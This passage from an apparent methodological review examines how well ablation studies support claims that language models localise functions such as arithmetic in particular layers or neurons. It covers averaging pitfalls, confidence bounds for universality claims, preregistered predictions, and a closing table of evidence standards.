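| Nepal and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B and descendants, layers 0–31 | Layers 15 and 18 |
| Fartale and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, layers 0–27 | Layers 1, 2 and 18 |
| *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* | Mixture of experts, layers 0–31 | Middle layers |
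| *Selective Neuron Amplification in Transformer Language Models* | Language model | Layer 8 for arithmetic, 10 for logic |
| *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* | Vision-language models | Late layers |

Two of these rows include the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but list no layers in common. Both results may be correct, since the tasks and methods differ, but neither set of layers can be described simply as where this model reasons. A claim about location should hold across different methods in one model before anyone extends it to other models.

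Models with similar representations can respond differently to ablation. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, gave three models pairs of sentences that used the same word with different meanings, such as a river bank and a bank for money. In GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B, the word's two vectors were furthest apart in the middle layers and moved closer together later. They then zeroed the residual stream at one layer and measured how much of the difference between the model's two predictions disappeared. In Llama, zeroing a late layer still removed about 95% of the difference. In Qwen, zeroing any layer up to about layer 30 of 64 removed all of it, but the effect then declined to about 10%. In GPT-2, the effect declined steeply after layer 6 of 12. Zeroing the residual stream is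 harsher than skipping a layer, so some of this contrast may reflect how each architecture reacts to zeros.

Neuron-level results agree more closely, if the claim is only that specialised neurons exist. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) selected the most important 1% of neurons in each layer of six mixture-of-experts models. These sets overlapped by 51 to 68% between samples from the same domain and by 8 to 13% between samples from different domains. This extends the pattern reported by Han and colleagues to a somewhat different architecture. But neurons also specialised by task format in every model, which adds to the suspicion that some apparent domains are really types of question.

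*Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) offers similar evidence. In all seven models, a few neurons mattered for all seven tasks. After the researchers removed those, suppressing the remaining neurons for one task harmed only that task. The neurons were not consistently in the middle layers, where earlier work had placed them, and the study suggests the earlier result depended on short, general-knowledge questions.

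The type of neuron also matters. *RACE* (2026) ranks neurons by their importance for mathematics, code and ordinary text. Among attention neurons in the top 1% for at least one of the three, 26% were in the top 1% for all three. MLP neurons overlapped less, so a researcher who examined only attention would report a less divided network than one who examined only the MLP blocks of the same model.

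Very small units may not give a stable map. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, measured the importance of MLP neurons twice, on separate halves of the same data. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.06 for single neurons and 0.78 for groups of 100. Removing a whole group made the model worse for 45 of 50 such groups, although the effects of removing the neurons one at a time added up to an improvement for all 50. If a model's single-neuron ranking changes this much between halves of the same data, comparing such rankings between models makes little sense. This problem affects the sets that Han and colleagues used less, because each had more than 1,000 neurons.

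Distillation can also change a map. Mishra compared two distilled models with two instruction-tuned ones from the Qwen family, and measured how much each attention head helped predict the final answer once the model had written its reasoning. In the distilled models, one head accounted for 97% or more of the total importance. In the instruction-tuned models, the top head accounted for 26% and 60%. This is compatible with the stable layers that Nepal and colleagues found, because the model has usually stated the answer in its reasoning and has very little left to predict. Later training can therefore alter one map and leave another unchanged.

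### What architecture alone would produce

Many studies have found that the first layer matters most. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that removing any other layer barely raised perplexity. The first layer also seems to have been vital in the Qwen hybrid that Borobia and colleagues tested, even though most of that model's layers use linear attention. *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components* (2020) found a related pattern in translation models, where most types of component mattered more in the bottom and top layers than in the middle ones.

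The tuned-lens paper describes experiments from 2016 on ResNets, image-recognition networks with residual connections like those of a transformer. The ResNets tolerated the loss of most layers but not the first, while networks without residual connections did not tolerate the loss of layers. Because ResNets process images rather than text, the pattern can't be specific to language.

A simple calculation shows how the residual stream could produce it. Suppose a token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers have equal lengths and point in unrelated directions. After layer *k*, counting from 1, the stream is the sum of *k* + 1 such vectors, so layer *k* supplies 1/(*k* + 1) of its squared length. The first layer supplies half and the twentieth supplies less than 5%. Removing the first layer therefore changes the next layer's input much more than removing the twentieth does, even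 if every weight is random.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because it predicts a gradual decline in importance, while the tuned-lens study found a sharp drop after the first layer. It also doesn't explain why the last layer matters. But it is enough to show that we can't infer what early layers do from the finding that they matter most. Lad and colleagues also think the residual architecture partly explains why the middle layers are so robust.

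Untrained networks score at chance on benchmarks, so they have no accuracy to lose and can't be used to test whether an ablation map, which shows the layers that matter for each task, reflects training. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) describes a possible alternative, transformers whose layers keep their random starting weights while training adjusts only the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens. These networks learned tasks involving arithmetic, memorisation and ordinary text. If ablating such a network showed that arithmetic and memorisation depended on different layers, training the layers could not be the reason. If only the first layer proved fragile, the more detailed maps of ordinary models would be more interesting, because the extra detail might come from training the layers.

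Reseeding, which means training the same design on the same data from several random starts, would test whether a function's location stays the same. None of the large-model studies above did this. If two such copies did arithmetic in different layers, there would be no reason to expect the layer to be the same in another model family. The test takes a lot of compute for a model with billions of parameters, but is feasible for small ones.

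### Averages and correlations that hide differences

To compare models with different numbers of layers, researchers often convert layer numbers to percentages of depth. Han and colleagues did this before averaging the positions of important neurons over six models. The average is a fair summary if the models have similar profiles, but Qwen and Llama have their critical layers for mathematics at different depths. The positions of those layers average about 69% of depth, which is roughly layer 19 in Qwen and layer 21 in Llama, and neither layer is critical in its model.

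Layers in different models may not have the same function just because they have the same number or are at the same percentage of depth. Layer 23, which mattered for GSM8K in Qwen3-8B, is only 66% of the way through that model's 36 layers, so it comes proportionally earlier than layer 23 in Qwen2.5-7B.

Models can easily agree by chance when the bands of depth are wide. If each of three models had one critical layer at a random position, all three layers would fall in the same third of their networks one time in nine. Agreement becomes even more likely when researchers choose the bands after looking at the data. Scott and colleagues based their bands on their early results, and the "late" band starts 75% of the way through GPT-2, 61% through Llama and 77% through Qwen.

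Rank correlations between whole profiles can also be misleading. Suppose two models each have 30 layers, and removing layer 1 does the most damage in both. Removing the layer that is critical for mathematics does the second most, but this is layer 15 in one model and layer 20 in the other. Among the remaining layers, the damage declines steadily with depth. The rank correlation between the two profiles is 0.88, even though the layer that someone mapping mathematics would want to find is different in each model.

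It is better to correlate selectivity, such as the drop in a model's mathematics score when a layer is removed minus the drop in its score on equally difficult trivia. The subtraction cancels most of the damage that removing an early layer does to every task. Researchers should also plot each model separately, so that readers can see whether the average resembles any of them.

### How many models are enough

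Suppose that a share *q* of all models are exceptions. The chance that *n* randomly chosen models all fit the claim is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share of exceptions that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For six models, this is 39%. Getting below 5% takes 59 models without a single exception, and getting below 1% takes 299.

These figures are accurate only if the models are independent, which they are not. The four Qwen models that Nepal and colleagues tested began with the same weights, so their agreement is weak evidence about other families. In the last column below, each family counts as a single observation.

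| Result | Models | Possible exceptions | Families | Possible exceptions, counting families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some layer is critical for mathematics (Nepal and colleagues) | 8 | 31% | 2 | 78% |
| Domains rely on different neurons (Han and colleagues) | 6 | 39% | 4 | 53% |
| The first layer is vital (Lad and colleagues) | 16 | 17% | 5 | 45% |

Even the last column may be too optimistic. Different companies train on much of the same web text, copy successful designs from each other, and train models on the output of other models. In the study by Nepal and colleagues, the distilled Qwen and the distilled Llama both learned from DeepSeek-R1, so the two families are not fully separate.

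Researchers use models whose weights they can download and whose size their computers can handle, so these models are not a random sample either. Outside researchers cannot ablate a closed model, because ablation requires changing values while the model runs, and the developer normally provides only text and sometimes token probabilities. A claim about "all language models" therefore includes many of the most capable ones without direct evidence. Developers could help by running a test that outside researchers had designed and publishing the score for every ablation. Until they do, a claim based on the evidence about separate neurons would be more accurate if it referred to "open-weight transformers with up to 123 billion parameters".

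Testing a fourth size of Pythia adds little support for a universal claim. A model with a hybrid architecture, one trained mainly on code, or one from a developer with its own data would be a harder test. One well-measured failure refutes a claim that allows no exceptions, however many other models fit it. A claim that covers only most models should specify the proportion.

### Predicting before looking

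Researchers can make a flexible claim fit almost any result after the fact. If the critical layer is at a different depth in another model, they can widen the range of depths the claim allows, and if no layer is critical, they can say the benchmark may have been too easy. They can avoid this by publishing their prediction before they examine a new model.

Mishra predicted that the models with the most importance concentrated in one head would lose the most accuracy when he pruned heads according to their effect on the final answer. Across his four models, the rank correlation between concentration and accuracy loss was −0.80, the opposite of what he expected. He reported the prediction as unsupported and the question as unresolved, and didn't present the reversed trend as a discovery.

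Mishra was right to be cautious about the correlation, because four models can come in 24 orders, and eight of those give a correlation of at least 0.80 in one direction or the other, so the p-value is 0.33. Even a perfect correlation would have a p-value of 0.08. Mishra also says that concentration and size are hard to separate because both highly concentrated models have 7 billion parameters. But his figures show that the two highly concentrated models are the distilled ones, one of each size, so distillation is the more obvious confounder.

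One could make good predictions from the results of Nepal and colleagues. For example, one could predict that, leaving out the first two layers and the last two, removing layer 23 from a new descendant of Qwen2.5-7B will cause the largest loss on GSM8K. If each of the remaining 24 layers were equally likely to cause the largest loss, this prediction would be right by chance 4% of the time.

Testing the claim on a new model family requires a rule that finds the critical layer without ablation. Nepal and colleagues grouped tokens with similar vectors at each layer, then measured how much the groups had changed since the first layer. On a long prompt of solved mathematics problems, the sharpest changes came at layers 20 to 25 in Qwen and 13 to 18 in Llama, and each range includes that model's critical layer. Nepal and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory. To test it, someone could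 find the corresponding six layers in a new model and publish the layer numbers before ablating any layers. Six layers are about a fifth of these networks, so finding the critical layer among them once would be weak evidence, but doing so in three models in a row would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

### Standards for the five claims

Each claim in the table below requires the evidence for the claims above it.

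| Claim | Test | Control | Replication | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The part affects the score | Ablate it and compare the answers question by question | A second ablation method, to check for disruption | New questions from the same benchmark | No loss of the claimed size, with enough questions to detect one |
| The part is selective for a function | Compare losses on tests of equal difficulty, and find another part with the reverse pattern | Matched random parts, judged by the difference between the losses | A second test of the function with a different answer format | Random parts show the same difference, or the loss follows the answer format |
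| The function is localised in a set of parts | Ablate the set, then check whether the set is sufficient when the rest carries no useful information | Sets of the same size that come from an equally thorough search | A new task that needs the same function | The function survives without the set, or fails when only the set is working |
| The network has a functional organisation | Predict which losses will be large for every combination of part and function | Groupings of the tasks by wording, format and difficulty | New tasks, another size of part and another ablation method | Format or difficulty predicts the losses as well as function does |
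| The organisation is universal | Register the map, the population and the definition of an exception, then test models that nobody has examined | Networks with random layers, and a simple map in which only depth matters | Different seeds, designs, training data and developers | More exceptions than the claim allows, or an equally good fit in networks with random layers |
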